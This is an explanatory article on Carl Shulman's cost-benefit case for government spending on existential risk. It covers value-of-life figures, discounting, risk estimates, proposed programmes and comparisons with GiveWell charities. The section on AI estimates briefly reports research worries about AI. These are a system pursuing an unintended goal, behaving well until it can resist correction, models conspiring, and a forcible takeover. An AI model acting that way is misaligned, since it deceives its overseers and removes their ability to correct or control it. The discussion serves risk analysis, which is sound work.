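# Carl Shulman's common-sense case for existential risk work (80,000 Hours Podcast #112)

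## The interview and the calculation at its centre

*Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* is episode 112 of the podcast from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Rob Wiblin conducted the interview, which runs for nearly four hours. 80,000 Hours released it on 5 October 2021 and rebroadcast it in January 2024. Shulman argues that governments should spend far more on preventing disasters that could kill billions of people, because the spending would pass the tests they already apply to other life-saving policies.

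Shulman was then a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied large-scale risks until it closed in 2024. An unsigned profile, AI Prophecy Index's *Carl Shulman*, also lists him as an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and a former director of careers research at 80,000 Hours. The conversation opens with his doubts about strong longtermism and his account of why governments prepare badly for disasters. It then covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and ends with about half an hour on whether the present is an unusually pivotal time in history.

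An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Philosophers concerned about these risks have often stressed the enormous number of future lives that extinction would prevent. That argument appeals most to people who accept longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well is a key moral priority. Will MacAskill, who has done much to popularise longtermism, defined it roughly this way on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He reserved the term "strong longtermism" for the more demanding view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our choices. Shulman's case is for people who accept neither view. In the show notes, 80,000 Hours describes the main reason for making these risks a top priority as "factual, not philosophical": the danger to people alive today is high, and reducing it is affordable.

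### How governments price a small risk of death

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs and benefits in money to decide whether the policy is worth doing. A policy passes if its benefit-cost ratio, the benefits divided by the costs, is above 1. Assessing a policy that saves lives therefore requires a price for a lower risk of death. Economists base that price on the willingness to pay of the people who bear the risk, which is the most they would give up to obtain the benefit.

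Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and that each would pay $400 to remove it. Together they would pay $4 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $4 million. This figure is the sum of what they would each pay to remove a very small risk, not a price that anyone has put on their own certain death or on the death of a named person.

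Shulman later wrote up the argument at length with the philosopher Elliott Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which describes two ways of finding the numbers. One is to survey people. The other is to look at how much they spend on bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. If two jobs differ only in that one adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $400 more, the wage gap implies the same $4 million. US agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European ones more on surveys. Both methods are imperfect. Workers in dangerous jobs may mind danger less than other people do, or misjudge it, and survey respondents have to say what they would pay for a change in probability too small to picture.

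### From $4 million to $2.2 trillion

The show notes set out the calculation in 80,000 Hours' wording. US agencies will spend up to $4 million to save an American life. There are about 330 million Americans, so saving all of them would be worth about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of human extinction over the next century is one in six, as the philosopher Toby Ord suggests in *The Precipice* (2020), then cutting that risk by 1% would be worth up to $2.2 trillion to the US government, in American lives alone.

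The 1% here is a relative reduction. It lowers the risk from one in six, or about 16.7%, to 16.5%, a fall of 0.17 percentage points. Multiplying $1,300 trillion by 0.17% gives the $2.2 trillion. A reader who took "1%" to mean a full percentage point, such as a fall from 17% to 16%, would be thinking of a programme six times as effective, worth about $13 trillion by the same arithmetic.

80,000 Hours adds that Shulman thinks a 1% reduction would cost much less than $2.2 trillion if the money were well spent, with a benefit-cost ratio "likely over 1000:1 today". That ratio implies a cost of about $2.2 billion or less, or under $7 per American. The ratio is so high because this implied cost is so low, but the calculation doesn't support the cost figure. It only sets an upper limit of $2.2 trillion on what the reduction is worth.

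Shulman and Thornley name Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) as one precedent for the approach. Posner was a US federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law. They also credit Seth Baum, who argued in 2015 that the case for preventing catastrophes need not appeal to benefits in the far future. The show notes list Posner, Larry Summers and Cass Sunstein as "famous economists" who promoted the argument directly. Posner and Sunstein are lawyers, though Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews the cost-benefit analyses of federal regulations.

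### Whether $1,300 trillion means anything

US economic output in 2021 was about $23 trillion, and the net worth of all American households was roughly $150 trillion. Americans could not pay $1,300 trillion for anything, even their own survival, so the figure is wrong as a statement of what they would pay to avoid extinction. It arises because the calculation applies a price for small risks to a certainty. Someone who would pay $400 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not pay 10,000 times as much to escape certain death, because almost nobody has $4 million.

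It weakens the conclusion less than one might expect, because the policy question also concerns a small change in risk. At $4 million per statistical life, a cut of 0.17 percentage points is worth about $6,700 a person, which many Americans could pay, particularly over several decades. The cut is about 17 times the standard 1 in 10,000 that economists usually study, but it accrues over a century. Spread evenly, it comes to 1 in 60,000 a year, well within the range of risks for which people really do make trade-offs, and is worth about $67 a person annually. One can also reach the $2.2 trillion without using the $1,300 trillion, by adding up 330 million payments of $6,700.

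The reply leaves open whether people would price this risk like the risk of falling off a roof. In an ordinary workplace accident, the victim's family, friends and country survive. Wage studies contain no evidence on what people would pay to avoid a death that took everyone else too, and it seems likely that they would pay more. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher value for preventing cancer deaths than accidental ones, since dying of cancer tends to be worse. Shulman and Thornley, who cite these recommendations, suggest that the same goes for deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics.

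A rougher check uses a threshold from medicine, where American analysts often cite $50,000 as the most worth paying for an additional year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley object that this threshold has no principled basis and dates from the mid-1990s; inflation and economic growth alone would have raised it above $100,000 by now. They estimate that preventing a catastrophe in 2033 would save about 14.6 billion American life-years, a little over 40 per person. At $100,000 a year, those years are worth slightly more than $4 million per person, close to the figure in the show notes, and at the old threshold they are worth about half that.

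Shulman also suggested a much lower minimum value in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said that someone asked to value the ruin of civilisation by an asteroid could answer that "it's probably worth more than one year of GDP". If the loss were only one year of US output, cutting the risk by 0.17 percentage points would be worth a little under $40 billion, still about 17 times the $2.2 billion cost. So the larger valuation could be more than fifty times too high and the case would still hold, provided that the cost estimate is anywhere near right.

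### What US agencies use now

The $4 million figure was already out of date when the episode appeared. The Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) gives the department's first official value as $2.5 million, in 1993. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) puts the value at $9.1 million in 2012, $11.8 million in 2021, and now $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. The EPA and the Department of Health and Human Services both used about $12 million in 2021. "Up to $4 million" was therefore about a third of what large agencies were using, and correcting it would strengthen Shulman's conclusion.

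Omitting discounting has the opposite effect. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which analysts scale down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* gives an example in which, at 7%, a cost of $200 million that begins a year later counts as $187 million. (OIRA, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, is the White House office that Sunstein once ran.) The reduction compounds over time, so a life valued at $4 million and saved a hundred years from now is worth about $550,000 today at 2%, about $208,000 at 3%, and about $4,600 at 7%.

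The show notes give a death in 2120 the same weight as a death next year. The table below redoes the calculation, assuming that the reduction in risk is spread evenly over the hundred years and that the population and the value of a life stay constant.

| Value of a statistical life | No discounting | 2% a year | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million (show notes) | $2.2 trillion | $0.95 trillion | $0.70 trillion | $0.31 trillion |
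| $11.8 million (Department of Transportation, 2021) | $6.5 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $0.93 trillion |
| $14.2 million (Department of Transportation, 2025) | $7.8 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

Using the department's current value and a 3% rate gives $2.5 trillion, so the two shortcuts in the show notes roughly cancel out. Even the least favourable figure in the table, $310 billion, is about 140 times the implied cost.

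Discounting also affects how much of the total comes from people already alive today. The calculation counts whichever Americans are alive when disaster strikes, and late in the century most of them will be people who were not yet born in 2021. This is slightly at odds with an argument about the present generation. Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by looking only one decade ahead. A high discount rate also partly avoids it, because at 7% about half of the total comes from the first ten years, when nearly everyone at risk was already alive in 2021.

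The government's discount rate has changed twice since the interview. Its main guide for regulations is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), OIRA's parent body. The 2003 version told agencies to use 3% and 7%. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB issued a revision in November 2023, applied it to newly proposed rules from March 2024, then rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text. The revision set a single rate of 2%, falling in stages to 1.1% for effects in the distant future, which would have given more weight to slow-developing risks. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* traces the reversal to President Trump's Executive Order 14192. Susan Dudley, an earlier head of OIRA, told E&E News that revoking the revision was "the right thing to do".

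Much of what Shulman wants is spending rather than regulation, and spending programmes fall under a different document, Circular A-94. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also revoked the 2023 version of that circular and restored the 1992 version, whose standard rate is 7%. An official analysing a prevention programme today would therefore start from the right-hand column of the table.

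Such analysis is still required. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reported in November that two researchers were still asking OIRA to exempt tax rules from the requirement. But practice on valuing lives has changed. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had valued each child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

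The EPA made a larger change in January 2026, when a rule on power-plant turbines stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants. The agency said the estimates were too uncertain and that it would not price the benefits until it was "confident enough in the modeling" (ABC News, 2026). Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied to critics that the EPA would still consider lives saved when it sets pollution limits. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told Planet Detroit that using a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented".

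The change covers two pollutants, and the EPA has kept the value of a statistical life. Its reasoning is still awkward for Shulman's argument, which depends on governments applying their usual tests to risks with no track record. If an agency leaves deaths from soot out of its calculations because the estimates are too uncertain, despite decades of health data, it would have to leave out human extinction as well.

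## How likely the disasters are and what prevention would cost

Nobody has decades of data on human extinction, so Shulman has to use judgement to estimate both the size of the risk and the price of reducing it, and his estimate of the price is less reliable.

### From one in six to 1% a decade

Ord's estimate of one in six covers existential risk from all sources, including 10% from artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human abilities across the board) and 3% from engineered pandemics. He gets the 10% by multiplying a 50% chance that such AI arrives by 2120 by a 20% chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000, because a catastrophe is not existential if humanity recovers, even after thousands of years. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*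 (2020), he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war much higher, at about 5%.

Shulman and Thornley estimate the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use this instead of existential risk because people alive today care whether they will die as well as whether humanity eventually recovers. They take Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, and treat the three as independent. The chance of escaping all three is then 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk over the century, which matches Ord's one in six only by coincidence.

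If the risk is the same in every decade, 17% a century is 1.85% a decade. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people in a world of fewer than 9 billion would kill at least five in nine, so each American's risk of dying in one over the decade is about 1.03%. This falls to roughly 1% after allowing for people who will die of something else first. Shulman and Thornley say that is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

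Some of these steps probably overstate the risk. The 5% counts every full-scale nuclear war as killing 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sun. Some scientists doubt that the smoke would do so much damage, and Shulman expects a milder nuclear winter than the study behind the assumption, though still with deaths in the billions. Shulman and Thornley's own estimate for nuclear war is nearer 3%. Ord's 10% for AI also includes cases where a system permanently takes power from humanity but leaves most people alive, which would not count as a global catastrophe. The 3% for pandemics, by contrast, leaves out any that would kill 5 billion people without ending civilisation, and Shulman and Thornley think there is a significant chance of one.

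Other forecasters' estimates differ widely. One published estimate puts the yearly risk of nuclear war between the US and Russia at 0.38%, and another puts it between 0.02% and 0.5%. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the second range would compound to between 2% and 39% over a century. In 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070. Its forecasts also implied a 7.6% chance that an engineered pathogen would cut the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, the median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause human extinction by then.

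### The estimates for AI

More than half of the 17% comes from AI, for which the evidence is the least direct. Shulman and Thornley base their argument on how developers train AI systems, which is by rewarding behaviour that scores well. A system can score well in training while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the model kept going right. That mistake was harmless, but a much more capable system might realise that its developers would correct its goal if they noticed it, and behave well until it was strong enough to resist.

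Shulman's own estimate of the chance of a forcible AI takeover has risen. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he said he might have put it at 10% in the 2000s, partly because he expected much more time to prepare, but now put it at "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. He meant AI systems overthrowing the world's governments, not people willingly sharing power with them. He didn't say that the takeover would happen this century or kill most people, but if both were true, replacing Ord's AI estimate with his would raise the 17% total risk to between 26% and 31%.

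Shulman gave two main reasons for not being more pessimistic. First, developers will start with weaker systems, and can set up situations that tempt a model to lie or cheat before it can reliably tell when it would get caught. Second, even if a model has bad motives, developers may still be able to use it for safety research, because training will keep pushing it to produce results that people rate highly. Models that conspired together would have to do so under this pressure, which no human rebellion has faced.

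AI researchers generally give lower estimates. Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 of them and found a median estimate of existential risk of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. That dependence on wording is a reason for caution. Shulman and Thornley mention an earlier survey in which small changes of phrasing moved researchers' answers implausibly far. Jones, a Stanford economist, uses a baseline of 1% over the next decade, close to the 1.05% that Ord's figure implies.

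### What $400 billion would buy

Shulman and Thornley propose that the US spend up to $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go towards reducing biological risks: better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory that would test wastewater and waterways for new pathogens. To reduce the risk of nuclear war, they suggest, among other things, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of the systems that control the weapons. For AI, they suggest research on safety and governance. Their itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

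The table sets those costs beside the risk per decade that each of Ord's figures implies.

| Danger | Risk over a century | Risk per decade | Proposed spending over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 1.05% | up to $10 billion |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 5% | 0.51% | up to $10 billion |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 0.30% | about $300 billion |

About 94% of the money would therefore go to the smallest of the three risks. That may be sensible, since governments know how to buy vaccines and masks but know much less about how to spend money to make AI safe. But this allocation makes the estimate of the programme's overall effect harder to accept.

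Shulman and Thornley expect the whole programme to cut the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 lives in expectation across a population of 330 million. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade and gets the whole benefit at the end. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, would exceed the cost on its own.

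Those inputs are deliberately cautious. The authors think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect. With that estimate, the department's main 2021 value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, they get a ratio of just over 20.

| | Cautious inputs | Central inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
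| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.6 | 20 |
| Smallest cut that covers the cost | 0.06 points | 0.025 points |

At the department's current value of $14.2 million and the 7% rate, a 0.1-point cut would be worth about $1.3 trillion, or 3.3 times the cost.

The programme has to reduce the risk by between 0.025 and 0.06 percentage points to be worth the money. Shulman and Thornley's estimate that it would achieve 0.1 points is a judgement, which they support with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours in 2025 but differ in whatever we are unsure about, with each possibility appearing in proportion to the evidence for it. They claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least one world in 1,000, which they call "a low bar".

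The assumed reduction in risk looks larger given that, on Shulman and Thornley's figures, only about 18 of the 1,000 worlds have a catastrophe to prevent. Saving one of the 18 seems plausible, but the preferred figure of 0.5 points means saving five, more than a quarter of them. Even if $300 billion of biological defences removed the whole 0.3-point risk from engineered pandemics, the other 0.2 points would have to come from the $20 billion for AI and nuclear weapons, and Shulman and Thornley concede that experts disagree about whether the nuclear measures would help. They think the pandemic risk is probably higher than Ord's 3%, which would make the 0.5-point reduction more plausible.

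The case is more persuasive when the pandemic and AI spending are considered separately. The pandemic measures cover their cost if they remove about 15% of the risk from engineered pandemics on the cautious inputs, or about 6% on the central inputs. The AI spending is so small that it covers its cost by removing about 0.14% of the AI risk, even on the cautious inputs.

This is much less of a bargain than the one in the show notes, where $2.2 billion for 0.17 points works out at about $13 billion a percentage point. The chapter's programme would cost $800 billion a point if it achieves 0.5 points and $4 trillion a point if it achieves 0.1. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* gives a figure between the two, at $100 billion or more for a further point. Part of the gap arises because the show notes describe money well spent,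 whereas the chapter averages over a long list of measures, the best of which would do better than the rest. But the chapter's prices are 60 to 300 times the one in the show notes, which suggests that nobody knows what a reduction in risk costs.

### How wrong the risk estimates could be

The philosopher David Thorstad, a persistent critic of calculations like these, argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that longtermists overvalue prevention in three ways. They credit a policy with lowering risk over the whole future when it affects only a limited period. They ignore the remaining dangers, any of which could cut short the future the policy saved. And they neglect how populations really change over time.

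All three errors inflate the value of the distant future, which Shulman and Thornley leave out of their estimate. The remaining dangers affect that estimate slightly, since someone who survives a pandemic in 2035 could die in a nuclear war in 2050. But at under 2% a decade, those dangers remove only a few per cent of the life-years saved.

Thorstad's doubts about the probabilities are more of a threat. In an interview, *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, he discusses the worry that people overestimate existential risk, and the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Shulman and Thornley accept that their estimates are rough, but reply that the risks often only have to exceed some low value for prevention to be worth its cost. That value depends on the inputs. If the programme always removes the same share of the risk, then on the central inputs it breaks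 even when the risk of global catastrophe is a little under 1% a century. On the cautious inputs, the risk has to be about 11%, so anyone who is sceptical about the risk has to be fairly optimistic about the programme to support it.

A related worry is that people have often predicted disaster and been wrong. Shulman and Wiblin spend about 15 minutes of the episode on such false alarms. In an extract in *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, Shulman describes looking for threats by going through the major sciences one by one, along with other people's lists of possible disasters, and putting the candidates in a spreadsheet. This is a good way to avoid missing a danger, but it offers less protection against believing in a false one.

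Past false alarms should lower one's confidence in new warnings, but it is unclear by how much, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Prevention can also be worth paying for even if the disaster probably won't happen, as with fire insurance. At a benefit-cost ratio of 20, the spending would break even if 19 in 20 warnings of this kind were baseless, but at a ratio of 1.6, it would break even only if no more than about four in ten were.

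Ord's estimate can only be right if the danger of extinction has risen sharply and recently, because our species almost certainly would not have survived some 3,000 centuries with a one-in-six risk in each. That claim may raise the suspicion that people always think their own time is special. The risk from natural disasters has not risen. Shulman told 80,000 Hours to expect an asteroid on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs about once in a million centuries. But nuclear weapons have existed for only a single human lifetime, and engineered pathogens and advanced AI are newer still.

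Shulman argues in the episode that technological progress cannot keep up its present pace for long. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would end up about 10^86 times its original size, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The current period of rapid change must therefore be brief by historical standards. *Time of perils*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, quotes him as thinking it "quite likely" that existential risk approaches zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology would make people immune to natural disasters.

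The cost-benefit case does not depend on any of this, because cutting the risk over the next ten years would save almost the same number of Americans now alive even if every later century were as dangerous as this one.

### A case from COVID-19 alone

Shulman and Thornley also make a case for prevention that leaves out unprecedented events, for people who distrust forecasts of them. One estimate, which assumed 625,000 American deaths, puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Confirmed deaths have since passed 1.2 million. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Cutting that risk by one fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures on their list would cost.

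The margin is thin, because the measures cost about $30 billion a year and would have to prevent nearly one such pandemic in five to justify that cost. Shulman and Thornley think this is "easily achievable". The estimate of one such pandemic a century is also based on very few cases. Still, a sceptical official could accept this part of the argument more readily than the rest, since a pandemic like COVID-19 has happened and economists have estimated its cost. It would justify almost all of the $320 billion programme even without counting the benefit of preventing something worse, but it doesn't support spending to reduce the risks from AI or nuclear war.

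### Jones on how much to spend on AI

Jones looks only at AI and asks how much a country should spend on making it safer, assuming that developers will build it anyway. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that value could justify spending around 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works.

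His model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years. At the end of it the danger strikes once or not at all. The best division satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of the person's remaining life, in years of consumption. With $10 million a life and consumption of $56,000 a year, V is about 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 2% of income.

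For his main results, Jones makes η depend on how much the country has already spent. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, safety spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the optimum to 29.5%.

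Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% and using a wide range of assumptions about how well spending works. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, again with no weight on future generations. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was very low or the spending ineffective. One per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion a decade for AI. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

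The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own prices, though. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. It removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones treats ten years of income as a single period but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes safety look about ten times cheaper than it is. Without the mismatch, even the first dollar of spending in the baseline would return less than it cost, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

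His rougher calculation still holds, but only as an upper limit on what complete safety would be worth. Whether a particular programme passes a cost-benefit test depends on how much it reduces the risk per dollar, and Jones is far more pessimistic about that than Shulman and Thornley. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, so a cut of 0.1 points costs about $34,000 per American, compared with about $1,200 in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case.

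## Whether the case needs concern for future generations

Shulman and Thornley's figure of $1,200 per American for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is a good price for the US government but a poor one for a charity. A US agency checks whether a programme saves American lives for less than about $12 million each. A donor who cares about people everywhere compares the programme with other ways to spend the money, and some charities save lives for a few thousand dollars each. Much of the dispute over whether Shulman's argument works without concern for future generations comes from treating these two tests as the same.

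### A government's price and a donor's

Shulman and Wiblin spend about 15 minutes comparing existential risk work with the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save and improve lives. In 2021 GiveWell estimated that it cost roughly $5,000 to save a life with bed nets, which protect children from malaria. The show notes imply a similar cost per life for preventing extinction. If a life is worth $4 million and the benefits are a thousand times the cost, each American life costs $4,000 to save.

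But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, and a programme that prevents extinction also saves everyone else at no extra cost. Counting everyone lowers the cost to about $170 per life saved, roughly a thirtieth of what it costs to save a life with bed nets.

The later $400 billion programme does much worse. Cutting the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points would save between 5 million and 25 million lives in expectation.

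| | Cost per American life | Cost per life worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Show notes | $4,000 | $170 |
| $400 billion programme, 0.5-point cut | $440,000 | $16,000 |
| $400 billion programme, 0.1-point cut | $2.2 million | $80,000 |
| Price to beat | $11.8 million (Department of Transportation, 2021) | about $5,000 (GiveWell, 2021) |

The programme easily passes the government's test but costs 3 to 16 times too much to pass the donor's. To match bed nets, it would have to save 80 million lives, which means cutting the risk by 1.6 percentage points when the total risk for the decade is only 1.85%. GiveWell's 2022 figure for saving a life with bed nets was $4,500, but any figure from $3,000 to $6,000 would give the same result.

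The parts of the programme compare very differently with bed nets, though. To match them, the $300 billion for pandemics would have to save 60 million people, equivalent to removing 1.2 points of risk. On Ord's figures, the whole risk from engineered pandemics is 0.3 points a decade. Including ordinary pandemics adds little. If one like COVID-19 kills 15 million people, cutting its yearly probability by 0.2 points saves about 300,000 lives over ten years. The $10 billion for AI would match bed nets if it removed about 4% of the AI risk. That doesn't seem far-fetched, but nobody has measured how much risk such spending removes.

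Both sides of this comparison need adjusting. Bed nets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average victim of a global catastrophe. But a donor can pick the best project on the list and doesn't have to pay the average price.

### Whether the size of the risk is enough

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, thinks the risks are large enough that the case doesn't depend on concern for future generations. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Nanda (2022) argues to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, that two claims justify most of their work on existential risk: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI is 10–20%. He doesn't consider himself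 a longtermist and gives distant future people significantly less weight than people alive today, but says this makes almost no difference to what he should do. He thinks opening a conversation with moral philosophy only gives newcomers another point they might disagree with.

According to *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias go further and argue that strong longtermism has no real practical applications, because the risks are near enough that most people have ample reason to prevent them anyway.

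A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. At $5,000 per life saved, eliminating that risk would be worth $400 billion. But donors can't simply pay to eliminate it, and its size doesn't show that another million dollars would reduce it. One reply to Nanda makes this objection and adds that many people in both fields think careless work could increase the danger. Another reply points to his concession that someone could accept his argument and still reasonably consider global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem. If so, a person may still need longtermism to choose between causes. Nanda answers that most such disagreements are really about the facts.

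Eli Lifland, a forecaster, tested the claim in 2022 by estimating what different causes would cost per life if future people counted for nothing.

| Cause | Cost per life | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $375 | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 (in human-life equivalents) | about ten times as effective as GiveWell's charities |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 | about a hundredth of the cost implied by a published estimate |
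| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell |

Taken at face value, Lifland's estimates make AI safety twelve times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. He concluded that the causes are roughly level, because estimates this rough could easily be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. For pandemics, for example, the published estimate was that removing 1% of the biological risk would cost $250 billion, or about $104,000 per life saved. Its authors called that conservative, so Lifland used a figure a hundred times lower. Without that adjustment, pandemic prevention would come last by a wide margin, at a cost per life close to the $80,000 for Shulman and Thornley's whole programme.

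A commenter noticed a further bias in favour of prevention. The estimates spread the risk over a century but treat all the victims as people alive today. By 2080 many of those people will have died, and the rest will have fewer years to lose.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, mostly agreed with Lifland. He had calculated that preventing existential catastrophe would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities if cutting the risk by one percentage point cost less than $234 billion, and he thought the first such cut might cost only $10 billion. But he expected donors and governments to spend tens of billions of dollars on reducing the risk over the coming decades, and by then an extra dollar might do 10 to 100 times less good than the early ones. Making existential risk the top priority would then probably require some concern for future generations, though much less than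 strong longtermism demands. Todd still agreed with Shulman that the US government should spend more on reducing the risk, even if only to protect its own citizens.

Alexander replied to Lifland that ordinary people don't choose causes by comparing costs per life. He argued that someone who could either help prevent the death of everyone they love or get chickens bigger cages would not start with that comparison. He also thought that a strict calculation would raise stranger questions than longtermism does, such as whether human extinction would be good for farmed animals. Lifland answered that people who devote their careers to a cause should do so for sound reasons.

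On the evidence in these posts, Lifland is right about donors. A donor who cares only about people alive today could reasonably fund AI safety, but would have to trust an uncertain estimate of what the money achieves over a much better-supported one for bed nets. Shulman's claim about governments still holds, because governments will pay far more to save a life. A programme that only just breaks even at $11.8 million per American life saves lives worldwide at about $430,000 each. To compete with bed nets, a programme would need a benefit-cost ratio of around 85, before discounting.

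### Strong longtermism as government policy

A longtermist might want governments to adopt concern for future people if it would strengthen the case for existential risk work. Shulman told Wiblin that strong longtermism didn't excite him, and in their chapter Shulman and Thornley argue against basing public policy on it. The argument they oppose has three premises: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will be good on average, and a future with more good lives is better. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the first premise in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. If all three are true, losing future generations would be so bad that almost any sacrifice today would be worth a tiny reduction in the risk of that happening.

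Shulman and Thornley say this "overshoots". A government that took the argument literally might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on technologies with even a very small chance of causing disaster. It might build self-sufficient underground colonies whose residents would live in permanent isolation, training to rebuild civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts to pay for this. Cautious regulation could also deny people new cures for disease. Voters would soon remove such a government, so Shulman and Thornley call the policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it.

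Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose that governments fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test, and no others. They claim that this would cut existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would, since the best measures against existential risk also save many lives soon, so governments would fund them under either policy. The additional measures that a longtermist policy would fund are less effective, and a measure also removes less risk when others are already in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only 0.25 more.

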